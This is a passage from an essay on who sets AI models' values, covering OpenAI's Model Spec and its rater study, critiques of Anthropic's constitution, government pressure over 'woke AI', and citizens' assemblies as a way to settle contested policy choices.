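Developers are reluctant to claim this role. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if models obeyed instructions based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions very broadly. The company also promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity. But a developer has to make some moral choices to decide what counts as objective.

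Written rules don't remove the need for judgement either. To compare its Model Spec with public opinion, OpenAI asked people to rank four possible answers to each prompt, and had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. It acknowledged that the document leaves room for interpretation, and that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced its reading. The model that applies the rules could therefore reproduce raters' inconsistencies. It also matters who can change the rules. The commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* objects that Anthropic's document doesn't say who must approve changes.

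Governments may also pressure developers. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was promoting Claude's neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against what it called "woke AI". A company that adjusts its definition of neutrality to suit one government may have to change it for the next.

For societal decisions such as kidney allocation, Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss a policy and try to agree. Unlike people answering a survey, members would hear reasons from people different from themselves, though they could still share a prejudice. They would probably do better to decide which facts should count before seeing any patients' cases, since committing to criteria in advance prevented discrimination in Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiment.
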